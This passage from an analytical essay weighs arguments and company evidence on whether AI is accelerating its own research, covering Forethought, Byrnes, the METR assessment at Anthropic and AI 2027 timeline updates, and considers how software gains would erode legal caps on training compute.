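Experiments are another possible bottleneck, because small tests can mislead. For example, training on human ratings would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. On fixed hardware, a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips. They might get around this by finding methods that improve large models without large tests, or building better training tasks. Ho suspects this is hard, since people would otherwise have done it already. He expects AI to speed up its own development but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at only about 15 percent.

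Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Each level of compute may open up a new set of useful algorithms that would make little difference in smaller models. The number available at past budgets would then be weak evidence of the number available at future ones. If an explosion began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP, there might be many algorithms left to find that are useless at 10^27. Later discoveries could also bring larger gains, because a method that gives a 3-fold gain today might give a 100-fold gain at a larger scale.

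This second argument mostly widens the uncertainty. It gives a reason to distrust the historical rate, but no evidence that there are many undiscovered algorithms. Those algorithms would also help a developer only after a further increase in compute, so the argument gives little reason to think an explosion on today's hardware is more likely.

### Byrnes's sudden arrival

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that the dangerous kind of AI will come from a new learning method closer to the brain's, and that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 30 person-years or less. In his view, this jump doesn't require a feedback loop in which AIs do AI research.

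His reasons follow from his low estimates of the brain's requirements. If the core method is simple and most of a mind's complexity comes from learning, a team that gets the core right will have finished most of the work. If the method needs little compute, the team will not have to wait for a larger data center. And if one graphics card can run a human-level researcher, a data center with 100,000 cards bought for language models could run 100,000 copies at once. Early versions of the method would look unimportant because language models would still be better at almost everything.

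The most obvious objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method by now. Byrnes can answer that language models also looked unpromising a few years before GPT-3, and that companies doing well with one method have little reason to search for another. These replies suggest that an undiscovered method could exist, but not that it will be found soon.

New technologies also rarely arrive nearly finished. The Transformer partly supports Byrnes, because later refinements added little to the original design. But its advantage became enormous only with large budgets, which gave everyone years of warning. A method that worked brilliantly on one graphics card would have to show that kind of advantage without a large budget.

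Learning takes time as well. A card that matches the speed of human thought would need 18 years to accumulate 18 years of experience. A team could shorten this with many more chips, but only if the learning can be split among them or run much faster than real time.

Finally, if language models automate AI research within a few years, they could discover Byrnes's method before humans do. His scenario would then be one possible outcome of the software-only acceleration. How likely this is depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research.

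### Reports from inside the companies

Google DeepMind concluded in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole, partly on the basis of a survey of 12 senior staff (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; summarized in Russian in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person's work. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute.

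At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. In a Financial Times interview described in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed the faster pace of development to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The company had released several models since the October report, so the situation may have changed. But the report contains measurements, while Mint gives no figure for the speed-up he described. The measurements do not rule out a modest effect, since the index was rising about 30 percent faster than before.

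The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR researchers spent 11 weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they found that benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

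Software efficiency would have to improve much faster for benchmark scores to rise 1.9 times as fast without faster growth in training compute. Suppose training compute had been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, effective compute would now have to grow 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year. With training compute still growing fivefold, software efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold.

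But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. By the same arithmetic, 1.4 implies software gains of about 9-fold a year and 1.1 implies 4-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He said publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

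Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, far more than the twofold change in progress. They may have overestimated, but bottlenecks could also explain the gap. Thomas Kwa of METR has modeled one such bottleneck. If half of a team's time goes to work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion, then even instant coding can only double the team's output.

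OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows uneven progress. It estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models.

### Superhuman researchers in 2027

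The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, builds its forecasts around effective compute. Its model estimates how much effective compute a company needs before AI can replace its human programmers, then simulates how automation speeds up progress toward that level and beyond it. The project originally based this requirement on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. In August they added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

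METR's report led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a system that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human researchers to do so. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

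Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. That date moved later when they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself. Before the METR report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Either the forecasting model was badly wrong or the 1.7 is too high. If the true figure is closer to the low end of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

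Other forecasters disagree about how much to change their forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks shorter forecasts are right but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks fall far below what such forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing. His criticism applies more to forecasts based on time horizons than to METR's report, which measures the pace of progress at Anthropic, whose data he says are too sparse to use.

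### Legal caps on training compute

Some proposals to slow AI would forbid training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that sets the limit at 10^24, about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Better software would gradually weaken such a limit. The table shows how long it would take a legal run to match Grok 4, starting from the methods used to train it.

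| Yearly software gain | Basis | Years until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, core learning algorithm only | 24 |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, compute held at 10^18 FLOP | 10 |
| 3-fold | 2024 study of past models | 6 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 3 |

The draft agreement assumes that efficiency triples each year and therefore bans research on better algorithms, although such a ban would normally be a bad idea according to its own text. Forethought points out that if most past gains depended on growing budgets, efficiency would less than triple each year under a cap. The cap would then stay effective for longer, and the case for banning research would be weaker. Distillation complicates this argument because a developer could use the outputs of models trained before the cap to improve small ones.

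*AI 2040*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing the improvement of algorithms. But an invention whose advantage grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM would become nearly 50 times more valuable over that range. Even a crude version would then stand out, so the discovery would be hard to suppress.

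A software-only acceleration raises a different problem, because a cap on each training run does not limit the total number of chips. A company could still run many AI researchers and have them conduct thousands of experiments below the limit. The cap would slow them only if finding or using important improvements required large runs. If better training tasks are enough for progress, regulators would also have to limit the chips used for research.

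If Byrnes is right, no practical cap on compute would work. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for 18 years performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of the proposed limit. Its owner would not need a data center that inspectors could find. A cap on language models might also encourage researchers to look for the more efficient method he predicts.

OpenAI has suggested tracking what models can do instead of counting compute alone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, the company published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible measure for pacing development. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it falls whenever pretraining improves, whether through more compute or better methods. It would not reflect gains from reinforcement learning and other later training, and companies would have to agree on a common text for testing their models.
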